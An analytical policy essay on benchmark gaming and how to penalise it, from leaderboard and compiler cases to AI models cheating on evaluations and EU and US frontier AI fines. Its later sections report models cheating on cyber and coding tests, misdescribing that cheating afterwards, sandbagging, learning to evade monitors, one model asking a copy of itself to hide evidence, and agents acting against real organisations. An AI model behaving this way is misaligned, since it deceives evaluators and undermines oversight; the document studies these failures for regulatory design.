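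Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* cites an estimate that the optimisation could raise the overall integer score by 9 percent. ServeTheHome expected only a small effect, since the compiler had targeted one test out of ten. Both could be nearly right. SPEC's overall score is a geometric mean of the ten tests, so a 9 percent gain from one test would require that test to run about 2.4 times as fast.

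SPEC left the old results in its database with the note attached. Most dated from 2022, so buyers had relied on them for a year or more. Intel had written the compiler, but computer makers such as Dell had submitted the results, so the ruling disqualified the scores of companies that may not have known about the optimisation. The ruling did Intel little harm beyond bad publicity, because it had already released newer versions of the compiler whose results carried no such note.

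SPEC is also replacing its test, as Europe did with its laboratory test for cars. It is retiring the 2017 benchmarks on 17 November 2026 in favour of a new set. By then, compiler writers will have had about nine years to study the old programs.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena, now called Arena, ranks chatbots by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 models and advertised a score of 1,417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it in second place. Meta had entered an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, which was different from the version people could download. When LMArena added the downloadable version, it came 32nd.

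Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, whereas Bolar made its substitution in secret. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. LMArena also changed its policies and published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could read the answers. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) mentions more serious claims that Llama 4 had gained from paraphrased test material planted in its training data. A Meta executive denied them.

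Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of LMArena by Singh and colleagues, found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they liked best. Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the voting data, while the builders of 83 models with freely downloadable weights had received about 30 percent between them. A builder can use that data to train a model to give answers that voters like.

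LMArena replied that all builders were welcome to submit models, and that those that chose to submit fewer had not been treated unfairly. It also said that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense, since the public couldn't use those models.

The reply doesn't address the bias that comes from picking the best of many scores. Suppose a builder tests 27 equally good versions, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, no matter how many versions rivals could test. The operator can remove this bias by scoring the chosen version again on fresh votes. The builder would still benefit from what it learned about voters' tastes over 27 attempts, but the operator could limit the number of attempts, as ImageNet did, or publish how many each builder made.

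### What a voided score costs

Suppose the top place on a leaderboard is worth 10 a month to a builder, and the place its model deserves is worth 2. Gaming the leaderboard has a one-time cost of 5, and the model stays current for six months. A builder that games the leaderboard undetected gains an extra 8 a month for six months, or 48, for a net gain of 43.

If the operator always discovers the gaming after one month and moves the builder down to its deserved place, the builder still gains 8 − 5 = 3. Even when detection is certain, then, voiding the score deters gaming only if it happens within about 19 days, and SPEC took more than a year.

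A 12-month exclusion also takes away the place the builder would have earned honestly, which is worth 24 over the year. A builder caught gaming ends up 21 worse off than if it had been honest. With a chance *q* of detection, gaming earns 43(1 − *q*) − 21*q*, so exclusion deters gaming only when *q* is above 67 percent.

Like debarment, exclusion from a leaderboard does little to deter companies with no legitimate business to lose. Operators may also hesitate to exclude the best-known models, because a ranking without them is less useful to readers. Operators that can't impose heavy penalties for gaming have good reason to look for tests on which gaming helps little.

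### Why a ranking may never settle

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) analyses competition between builders as a game. Each builder has a model of fixed underlying ability, which its rivals know but the operator doesn't. The builder can put effort into training aimed at the benchmark, which raises the model's score but not its ability. The builder's payoff is the reward for its place minus the cost of that effort. The paper examines whether the game has a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no builder could do better by changing only its own effort.

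In one example, builder A's model deserves a score of 80 and builder B's deserves 78. Each extra point costs a builder 1 unit, and first place is worth 8 units more than second.

1. With no extra effort, A leads. B can overtake by spending slightly more than 2, so it does.
2. A spends enough to regain first place, and B responds in turn.
3. Once A has spent 6 and reached 86, B would have to spend more than 8 to overtake. First place isn't worth that much to B, so B stops spending.
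4. A now leads 86 to 78 and can save its 6 without losing first place. When A stops spending, B can overtake again.

Chen and colleagues prove that the ranking never settles if any builder can overtake the one directly above it for less than the reward for doing so. If the ranking does settle, it puts the models in the right order, and nobody spends anything on gaming. This assumes that ties go to the better model. The danger is therefore that the ranking keeps changing depending on who trained for the test most recently.

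A fixed reward for every point, as in the earlier example, avoids this instability. In a ranking, a point is worth a great deal if it lifts a builder past a rival and nothing otherwise. The problem is worst when scores are close together, as on old benchmarks where every model does well and new ones where every model fails.

Builders would be less tempted to game a leaderboard if rewards fell only slightly from one place to the next. The operator can't arrange this, because most of the rewards come from newspapers and customers who care about first place, but it does control the test.

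### Tuning every model before the test

The usual remedy for gaming is to keep a benchmark's questions secret. In the simulated market of *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, hiding the questions and the weight given to each ability narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most benchmarks. It widened the gap on a few, because the hidden weights were sometimes higher for abilities that users cared less about. Secrecy also doesn't stop a builder from training on similar questions, which most rules allow.

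Chen and colleagues examine a different remedy, tune-before-test, which Zhang and other researchers proposed in 2025. The operator gives every submitted model the same amount of training on the benchmark's kind of task, then tests it. Models already trained on such tasks gain much less from this than others do, so their head start mostly disappears. Builders also gain much less from further training of their own, because each round of training on a task adds less than the round before.

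To see how much less productive, they trained five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Each training step used eight examples. They fitted a curve to each model's scores and calculated how many extra steps a model would need to overtake the next one up:

| Steps of tuning by the operator | Fewest extra steps needed to change the ranking |
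|---|---|
| 0 | 18 |
| 3,000 | 384,668 |

If the operator does no tuning, a builder could change the ranking with 144 examples. After the operator tunes for 3,000 steps, the builder would need about 3 million. If each example takes the same effort, gaming would take about 21,000 times as much effort, even without a fine.

The operator may need far fewer than 3,000 steps. Chen and colleagues estimate that if a builder were willing to do up to 1,000 steps of training to move up one place, about four steps of tuning would be enough to deter it. That estimate seems unreliable, because it depends on exactly how the fitted curves behave at the start of training.

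The larger figure needs caution too. The experiment stopped at 3,000 steps, so 384,668 comes from extending the curves more than a hundred times further than the data. The result also depends on these conditions:

- With equal preparation, the better model scores higher.
- Training for the test brings diminishing returns, and each model's score eventually levels off.
- A weaker model doesn't find it easier to catch up with a stronger one at high scores than at low ones.
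- The cost of each further unit of effort doesn't fall.

The curves fitted these conditions on Winogrande, and Chen and colleagues did the same exercise on eight other benchmarks. But they used a single family of models, treated size as a measure of ability and assumed that all five models had about the same practice beforehand. Models from rival companies may differ in all these respects. The theory also leaves out random errors in scores and assumes that builders know how good their rivals are.

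If a builder has trained its model on the actual test answers, that model could still score higher than an equally able model that wasn't trained on them, however much shared practice both receive. Tune-before-test therefore deals with coaching but still needs secret questions to deal with leaks.

If the operator of a safety benchmark trains every chatbot to refuse hazardous requests and then counts the refusals, it measures how safe each chatbot could become, but the public will use the chatbot as it was before that training. A regulator could use these scores to compare how well models respond to safety training, though it would have to base approval on a test of the version the public will use. Builders would also have to let the operator retrain their models, and companies that keep their models secret may refuse.

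Even if the method works perfectly, it only removes the benefit of gaming, as the penalty did under the reward per point. It does not by itself lead builders to do more safety work or change their underlying ability.

### A stricter mark, and passing some that should fail

A regulator with a pass mark could instead allow for gaming when it sets the mark. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) works out the best test for a regulator when firms can fake their results at a cost. Its main example is the emissions defeat device. Firms in the model can fake quality but can't improve it.

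Suppose the regulator wants to approve only chatbots that truly give at least 900 clean replies out of 1,000. Approval is worth 100 to a builder, and faking each extra clean reply costs 2, so a builder will pay for at most 50 fake replies. If the regulator sets the pass mark at 900, every builder with a true score of 850 or more can pass. If it sets the mark at 950, only builders with a true score of 900 or more can pass, though those below 950 have to fake some replies to do so.

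This stops working when faking costs less. If each fake reply costs 0.8 and approval is worth 100, a builder can fake up to 125 replies without losing money, so even a pass mark of 1,000 would let in chatbots with a true score of 875. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the regulator does better by giving some substandard products a chance of approval without faking. A builder at 880 would profit by 4 from faking, spending 96 to gain 100. If the regulator approves 4 percent of honest results of 880, that builder has no reason to fake, and its chatbot passes 4 percent of the time instead of always.

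The table applies their formula to three costs, assuming that true scores are spread evenly between 700 and 1,000 and that faking a lower score costs little.

| Cost of faking one reply | Mark | Chance of approval at a true 900 or more | At 899 | At 880 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 950 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 100% | 19% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 80% | 40% | 32% |

In the last row, the regulator also has to reject a fifth of the good chatbots, because guaranteed approval at 1,000 would tempt builders with very bad chatbots to fake their results. If faking cost nothing, the results would carry no information, and the regulator would have to reject every chatbot.

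A safety regulator would be very unlikely to announce that it will approve a third of the chatbots it knows fall 20 replies short. This policy looks reasonable in the model because the regulator's loss is proportional to the shortfall, so it loses as much by approving a chatbot at 880 as it gains by approving one at 920. If one bad approval could help somebody make a nerve agent, the regulator would put far more weight on avoiding bad approvals and might prefer to approve nothing until faking became harder.

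A builder at 900 has done all the safety work that the regulator really wants, but the stricter mark makes it spend the full 100 that approval is worth to fake its way to 950. The regulator also can't punish that faking without shutting out products it wants to approve. In practice, such a builder might do more safety work instead, which would be a good result, but the model doesn't include that choice.

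Penalties still matter in this design, because the cost of faking can include expected fines. A fine of 12 per faked reply, with a one-in-ten chance of detection, would add an expected 1.2 to the cost, raising it from 0.8 to 2 and moving the regulator from the second row to the first. The regulator would then no longer have to approve any substandard chatbots, but it would have to lower its mark to 950 at the same time. Otherwise the builders at 900 would have to fake 100 replies at a cost of 200 and would give up.

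Perez-Richet and Skreta also consider a test that reveals how much faking took place, so the regulator can give a good result less credit the more faking it sees. This approach helps most when faking takes little money or effort, and it is the only one that produces useful information when faking takes none.

### More audits, or a check on what happens afterwards

Every test described so far is run before the product causes harm. A regulator can also compare its score with what happens once people use it. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) simulates markets of 80 firms that learn by trial and error how closely to approach a legal limit. Each firm chooses among seven strategies, from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it.

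In a simulation, making a rule clearer and easier for a computer to check raised the share of firms operating just inside its limit from 36.7 to 41.1 percent. Harm to consumers also rose, from 0.175 to 0.202 on the simulation's scale. When the regulator responded by regularly updating the rule, harm fell to 0.194, but firms clustered around the new limit about as much as before.

He then added two measures. The regulator randomised the margin near the limit within which firms attracted audits, and it stepped in when a delayed and imperfect measure of actual harm rose too high. A separate set of runs compared this package with versions that lacked one part, and with extra audits alone:

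| Design | Chance of an audit | Harm | Firms just inside the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random margins and outcome check | 12% | 0.177 | 38.3% |
| Outcome check only | 12% | 0.179 | 38.9% |
| Random margins only | 12% | 0.197 | 39.7% |
| More audits alone | 16% | 0.196 | 40.8% |

Without the outcome check or the random margins, harm was about 11 percent higher than under the full package, even with a third more audits. Removing the random margins hardly changed harm, so almost all of the package's advantage came from the outcome check. With both measures in place, about 80 percent of firms still used strategies that came close to breaking the rules or broke them.

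This is weak evidence about real regulators. It comes from one author's simulation with synthetic numbers, and he chose the costs and harms of the seven strategies instead of estimating them from an industry. The simulation also concerns machine-readable rules in general, not AI benchmarks. The result fits the Volkswagen case, where road tests exposed what repeated laboratory tests had missed.

He notes that the outcome check works best when harmful conduct is easy to observe. For common chatbot failures, a regulator could count complaints or sample real conversations, with users' consent, and compare the share of harmful replies with the benchmark score. But if the harm is rare, such as a chatbot helping with one catastrophic attack in ten years, the regulator can't wait for outcomes and has to rely on the test.

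### Deposits

A private operator can require a deposit, although it can't impose a fine. Wohnig and colleagues propose deposits for PeerBench, a benchmark that would draw its secret questions from many contributors. Contributors and reviewers would lose their deposits for supplying malicious tests or persistently deviating from the consensus, and the platform would use the forfeited money to reward honest participants. Builders would pay no deposit, but proven leaks of test questions would lead to disqualification.

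The proposal guards against corrupt evaluators more than dishonest builders. Taking deposits from people who disagree with the consensus also seems risky, because the first reviewer to notice a bad test will be in the minority and would have a financial reason to keep quiet.

An operator could also ask builders for deposits. In the leaderboard example, a builder gains 43 if nobody notices the gaming and 3 if the operator voids its score after a month. If the chance of detection is one in two, a forfeitable deposit of 46 would remove the expected gain. If the chance is one in ten, the deposit would have to be 390, and few builders would deposit that much for a place in a voluntary ranking. Builders would also want somebody other than the operator to decide disputes, because an operator that keeps forfeited deposits would profit from ruling against them.

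## AI models that cheat on evaluations without being told to

Leaderboard operators penalise builders that deliberately game the rankings. AI models also cheat on evaluations when nobody at the company has asked them to, and it is less clear whether the builder should be penalised for that.

### The UK's cyber tests

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had checked for cheating had attempted it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if the model uses it as a shortcut to its goal and the action either falls outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. AISI applies the label without assuming that the model meant to deceive anyone.

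The models had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. The tasks required hacking, but only within set limits, and no prompt told the models to cheat. A separate AI model, the monitor, read the record of each run and flagged cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives each model's rate over 475 runs. The intervals below are calculated from those figures and assume the runs were independent.

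| Model | Builder | Runs with attempted cheating | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% | 11.0 to 17.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% | 9.6 to 15.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% | 8.5 to 14.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% | 6.5 to 11.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% | 5.4 to 10.2 |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is probably real, but most neighbouring models have rates too close to tell apart. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and its cheating, and concluded that the details of training largely shape the behaviour. This matters for liability because the builder controls the training.

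When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they did not consistently acknowledge the cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but called it allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding. The models' written reasoning was not much better evidence, because it often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

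These figures count attempts. AISI's staff also review test records by hand, and as far as they know, no cheating has inflated their published results. A fine for each attempt would punish builders for cheating that had not distorted any score. Total fines would also grow with the amount of testing. Even Claude Mythos Preview had about 37 flagged runs, and doubling the number of tests would have roughly doubled that count.

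### One model, three scores

Cheating did more damage to an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, and calculated the result in three ways:

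| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

A model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, depends on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of equal length. It solves 30 and fails 30 without cheating, and gets the right output by cheating on the other 40. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30 percent and the time horizon is shorter than these tasks. If the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, the rate is 30 out of 60, or 50 percent, and the horizon equals the length of the tasks. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 percent and the horizon is longer.

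METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is like voiding the score for a single task. This understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those 40 tasks honestly. The penalty is also weak because an honest failure scores zero too, so a model that can't solve a task loses nothing by trying to cheat. The rule therefore gives a builder that cares only about the score no reason to train the model not to cheat.

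The evaluator could subtract marks for cheating instead. If it detects half of all cheating, it would have to subtract one mark for each detected case to cancel the mark gained from each undetected one. But a model that solves many tasks and cheats on many others would get the same score as one that solves few and never cheats. Publishing the ability score and the cheating rate separately would preserve more information.

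Discarding the cheating runs removes the penalty but assumes that the model would have solved those tasks as often as the others. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, the score is too high. Discarding Sol's cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours. Counting cheating as success rewards it in full, and the score then mixes the ability to do the work with the ability to get around the test.

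The right rule also depends on what the score is for. When a high score earns approval, counting cheating as failure is the cautious choice. But METR was measuring abilities that could be dangerous, so a low score favoured OpenAI. If a regulator restricted every model with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol would be restricted under either of the other rules but not if cheating counted as failure. The usual penalty would then help the builder whose model cheated. A regulator setting such a limit should use the higher figures unless the builder can show they are wrong.

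METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. The cheating therefore made METR more dependent on the company it was evaluating. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, although METR says this did not change any of its conclusions.

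### How far the rates differ

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines its rates for four recent models with other rates from the same test that Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

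| Model | Builder | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. Small differences between rates mean little, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI builders.

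Cheating rates from different tests are not comparable. Sol's cheating stood out in METR's evaluation but not in AISI's, and METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested this on 22 models with 23 cybersecurity tasks. When models were not told to avoid cheating, they passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 percent honestly.

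The harshest instruction, which listed prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. But instructions increased cheating in four models, and the cheating that remained shifted towards more intrusive kinds. A regulator that fines builders according to such rates would have to set the wording of the instructions in advance. Otherwise, whether a builder is fined could depend on which prompt the evaluator chose.

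### When should the builder pay?

The evaluator can correct a false score no matter who is to blame for it. But before imposing a fine, the regulator could require proof of intent, proof of negligence, or no proof of fault.

Under an intent standard, the regulator fines a builder only if the builder meant its model to cheat, or found the cheating and submitted the score anyway. The main attraction is fairness, because a builder isn't fined for behaviour it never chose. AISI found such behaviour in every model it checked. But the standard also discourages builders from reading their test records and from searching for leaked questions.

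A negligence standard also covers builders that should have prevented or found the cheating, and EU law already applies both negligence and intent to general-purpose AI models. The standard holds builders responsible for decisions they control. They have also had plenty of warning. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) described the problem, and NIST, the US standards agency, writes that developers must design training tasks carefully so that models don't settle on unintended solutions.

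Reasonable care is hard to define. AISI warns that training the behaviour out may not be easy, so a high cheating rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The regulator may also know less about good training methods than the builder. The regulator could require specific steps, such as checking training tasks for loopholes, measuring cheating before submission, reading flagged records and keeping unedited logs, but some builders would then do only what was required.

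Liability without fault avoids this problem because the builder pays for a false score however careful it was. This gives the builder a reason to look for precautions that the regulator has never heard of. The same reasoning supports compensating outsiders, who can suffer damage when a model breaks out of a test.

However, the evaluator may also have been able to prevent the damage. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in July 2026 in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, so making the builder pay for all the damage would penalise it for conditions the evaluator chose. In another AISI test, staff accidentally made the task impossible, and the model's persistent cheating set off a security alert.

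### Three builders

Suppose a builder trains its model carelessly for high scores, and the model has a 30 percent chance of passing a safety test through cheating that nobody notices at the time. Reasonable care costs $6 million and reduces that chance to 10 percent. Each false pass causes an expected harm of $50 million. The regulator later discovers half of the false passes and fines the builder $100 million for each, so the expected fine per false pass is also $50 million. With all sums in millions, the expected cost of care and fines is:

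| Standard | Careless builder | Careful builder |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | 0 | 6 |
| Negligence | 15 | 6 |
| Without fault | 15 | 11 |

Under the intent standard, carelessness costs 6 less than care, which is a poor result when care would prevent 10 of harm. Care costs less than carelessness under both of the other standards.

Negligence and liability without fault treat a careful builder differently. Under liability without fault, the builder still expects to pay 5 for cheating that reasonable care didn't prevent. If the product would earn the builder 8 before the costs of care and liability, the builder stays in the market under negligence but leaves under liability without fault. Leaving is the right outcome if the product is worth only 8 to society, since care and the remaining harm together cost 11, but the wrong one if customers gain much more than the builder earns.

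Suppose also that an extra precaution would cost 2 and reduce the chance of a false pass from 10 to 4 percent. Under liability without fault, the builder would take it because it would save 3 in expected fines. Under negligence, the builder would take it only if the regulator knew about it and required it.

The third builder discovers the cheating after its model has passed, and has to decide whether to report it. Suppose losing the pass would cost it 20 in delayed sales. If it stays silent, it has an even chance of losing 120, so silence costs 60 on average. If liability without fault applies in full to builders that report themselves, reporting costs 120 for certain and the builder keeps quiet. Because a builder that reports also loses the 20 in delayed sales, its fine must be below 40 for reporting to cost less than silence.

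Under a negligence standard, a careful builder that reports its model's cheating pays no fine and loses only the 20 in sales. A careless builder still needs the discount as a reason to report. The intent standard also works well once the builder knows about the cheating, because staying silent is then deliberate and reporting costs only the lost sales.

Regulators could make a workable system by correcting every false score regardless of fault, fining builders for negligence, and fining them much more if they knew about the cheating and stayed silent. A builder that reported promptly would pay little or nothing beyond the cost of a new test. Liability without fault seems better suited to compensating outsiders, with the evaluator paying a share when its set-up contributed.

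### When less visible cheating is bad news

In the theory of concealment, a builder decides to spend money on hiding its gaming, but a model's cheating can become harder to see without anyone deciding to hide it. If a builder trains a model to avoid whatever its monitor flags, the number of flags falls whether the model learns to cheat less or to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

Suppose a model cheats in 10 percent of its runs and the monitor flags four fifths of those cases. After further training, the model cheats in 6 percent of its runs, but the monitor flags only a fifth of those cases. Flagged cheating has fallen from 8 percent of all runs to 1.2 percent, while undetected cheating has risen from 2 percent to 4.8 percent. A regulator that fines builders for flagged cheating would fine this builder much less than before, and less than a rival whose model cheats in 3 percent of its runs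 and is flagged every time.

For this reason, METR found it partly reassuring that Sol's faults were so easy to see. OpenAI had avoided training against the model's written reasoning, monitored its internal use extensively and shared incidents with METR, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR took these practices as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR also said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection.

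OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned or destructive actions in realistic workplace tests. This result and the 0.8 percent rate that Gray Swan measured for its successor may well be real improvements, but the rates alone can't show whether they are. A regulator could keep a monitor that no builder can access and compare its results with those of the builder's own monitor. If only the monitor used in training detected less cheating, the model had probably learned to avoid detection by that monitor.

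The regulator also has to protect the records it checks. Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, models the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face and finds that the agents had a motive to attack only if they were confident enough that the scorer checked how they reached their answers.

### Proving deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, or scoring low on purpose, is harder to prove than cheating that raises a score. Cheating usually involves a prohibited action that appears in the record, but a sandbagging model may only give a wrong answer, as a less capable model would.

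METR (2025) tested monitors on 10,919 records from 21 models. Given one cheating run and one ordinary run at random, the best monitor rated the cheating run more suspicious 96 percent of the time. For sandbagging, the figure was 91 percent. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes another study, in which AI auditors caught about 98 percent of cheating but only 71 to 81 percent of sandbagging. They also raised about three false alarms for every two cases they caught. All the sandbagging cases in that study were synthetic, so the auditors might do worse on real ones.

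Suppose a monitor catches 75 percent of sandbagging and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest runs. If a model sandbags in 1 percent of 10,000 runs, the monitor flags 75 sandbagged runs and 495 honest ones. Only 13 percent of the flags are correct, which is far too low to justify a fine based on any single flag.

A pattern across many runs is much better evidence than a single flag. In 1,000 runs, an honest model should produce about 50 flags, and rarely more than 65 by chance. A model that sandbags in a tenth of its runs would produce about 120. The comparison works only if the regulator knows the false alarm rate for that model, since some honest models may be flagged more often than others.

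Even 120 flags wouldn't show that anyone at the company had trained the model to underperform or had been careless. The regulator could respond without proving either, by restricting the model as if it had the dangerous ability until the builder produces a reliable test result. The FDA similarly stops reviewing a drug maker's applications when it doubts the data, without first proving intent. An honest builder may lose some months of unrestricted sales, so the regulator should offer a quick retest and publish the number of flags that triggers the restrictions.

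## Fines for misleading evaluations in frontier AI law

The European Union and three American states now have laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not name gaming safety benchmarks as an offence, so a regulator has to penalise it as another offence, such as a false statement about the results, a failure to test properly or, under the AI Act, a refusal to give access to the model.

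None of these three laws sets a score that a frontier model must reach before it goes on sale, but California and New York require large builders to set their own thresholds for dangerous abilities and explain what safeguards follow. Builders therefore often have the most to gain from a falsely low result, such as a sandbagging model's score on a biology test, because it spares them the cost of the safeguards. In the worked example, the $35 million that the builder saves by gaming could be that cost.

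The table lists the maximum fines. For a large company, each EU cap is a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Law | Conduct | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | builder of a general-purpose model breaks the Act, misleads the Commission or refuses access | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
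| EU AI Act, Article 99(5) | company misleads a national authority or an approved testing body | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million | main duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | large builder makes a false statement, omits a required document or incident report, or breaks its own safety framework | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | the same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
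| Illinois, SB 315 | large builder violates the Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

### What the European Commission can ask a builder

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask the builder of a general-purpose model for the documentation that the AI Act requires and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must mention the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The builder's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the builder remains fully responsible for what they send.

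Under Article 91, an incomplete answer could lead to a fine even if everything in it is accurate. Ernst & Young gave this kind of answer when the SEC asked about cheating, listing five old matters and leaving out a new one.

Suppose the Commission asks how the chatbot from the first section raised its score from 86 to 90 percent, and the builder leaves out that it trained the model on 40 of the test questions. The Commission could fine the builder for the misleading answer without deciding whether the training broke the law. If the builder admits the training, the Commission has to show that the test fell short of what the Act requires. Mills (2026) explains in *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* that builders of models with systemic risk must evaluate them under standardised protocols, try to provoke bad behaviour and document the results. A test on leaked questions would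 probably fail to meet these requirements, but the Commission might have to argue this in court.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, deals with sandbagging more directly. Builders that sign its safety chapter agree to bring out a model's full abilities with up-to-date methods, such as fine-tuning it or giving it better tools. They also agree to reduce the risk that the model deceives its testers, and to at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse it. A builder that signs therefore breaks a commitment if it makes only a weak effort in its tests, even if it hides nothing.

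Companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, mostly answer to national authorities rather than the Commission. Article 99(5), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers misleading answers to those authorities and to notified bodies, the organisations that check products before sale. Its percentage cap on fines is a third of the cap for misleading the Commission about a general-purpose model. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the two caps are $200 million and $600 million.

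### Testing the model itself

*Article 92* lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself when the builder's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The office can demand access to the model through the usual programming interface or by other means, including the source code.

Under the first ground, a false answer that looks complete could delay the test that would expose it, because the AI Office would have no obvious gap to point to. The second ground avoids this problem, but only for models that pose a systemic risk.

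The detailed rules date from July 2026 and appear in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Several of them would make particular kinds of gaming harder:

- The Commission can ask for every level of access that the builder's own employees have, including the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the computers that run it. An evaluator with that access could check whether the tested version is the one that customers use.
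- Evaluators may inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it. This should help them look for a defeat device, since they can alter whatever the model might use to recognise a test.
- The builder may not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede the evaluation.
- The Commission can make the builder switch off logging that would record the evaluators' activity. Otherwise the builder could collect the questions and train on them before the next test, much as KPMG prepared for inspections with a stolen list.

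The builder still learns that a test is coming, because the request must state its purpose, its reasons and a deadline. In Gujarat, by contrast, the engineering colleges repeated readings without telling auditors which ones. The Commission could partly offset the builder's advance notice by also testing the public version as an ordinary customer.

The Commission can appoint outside experts of its own choosing to do the work. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI company, and whether the expert had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The builder can object to an expert on grounds such as a lack of independence, but it can't pick a replacement. Having the Commission choose the experts removes the main problem with the old Gujarat audits, in which each plant hired its own auditor. However, an expert who hopes to work for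 a builder two years later may still have a reason to be lenient.

### How the Commission sets a fine

Under the provision on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine the builder of a general-purpose model on four grounds:

1. It broke a relevant provision of the AI Act.
2. It ignored a request for information or gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.
3. It failed to carry out a measure that the Commission had requested, such as reducing a risk.
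4. It refused access for an evaluation.

In each case, the builder must have acted "intentionally or negligently", so the Commission can fine a builder that should have noticed its model was cheating on tests.

In setting the fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and whether the amount is proportionate and appropriate. It also considers the builder's commitments, including those in the code of practice. This list omits the builder's gain and its chance of escaping detection, whereas the US Clean Air Act at least includes the gain. The Article also requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and the Commission could argue that a fine can't be dissuasive unless it reflects the chance of getting caught. A builder that saved $35 million would surely object that a $350 million fine is disproportionate.

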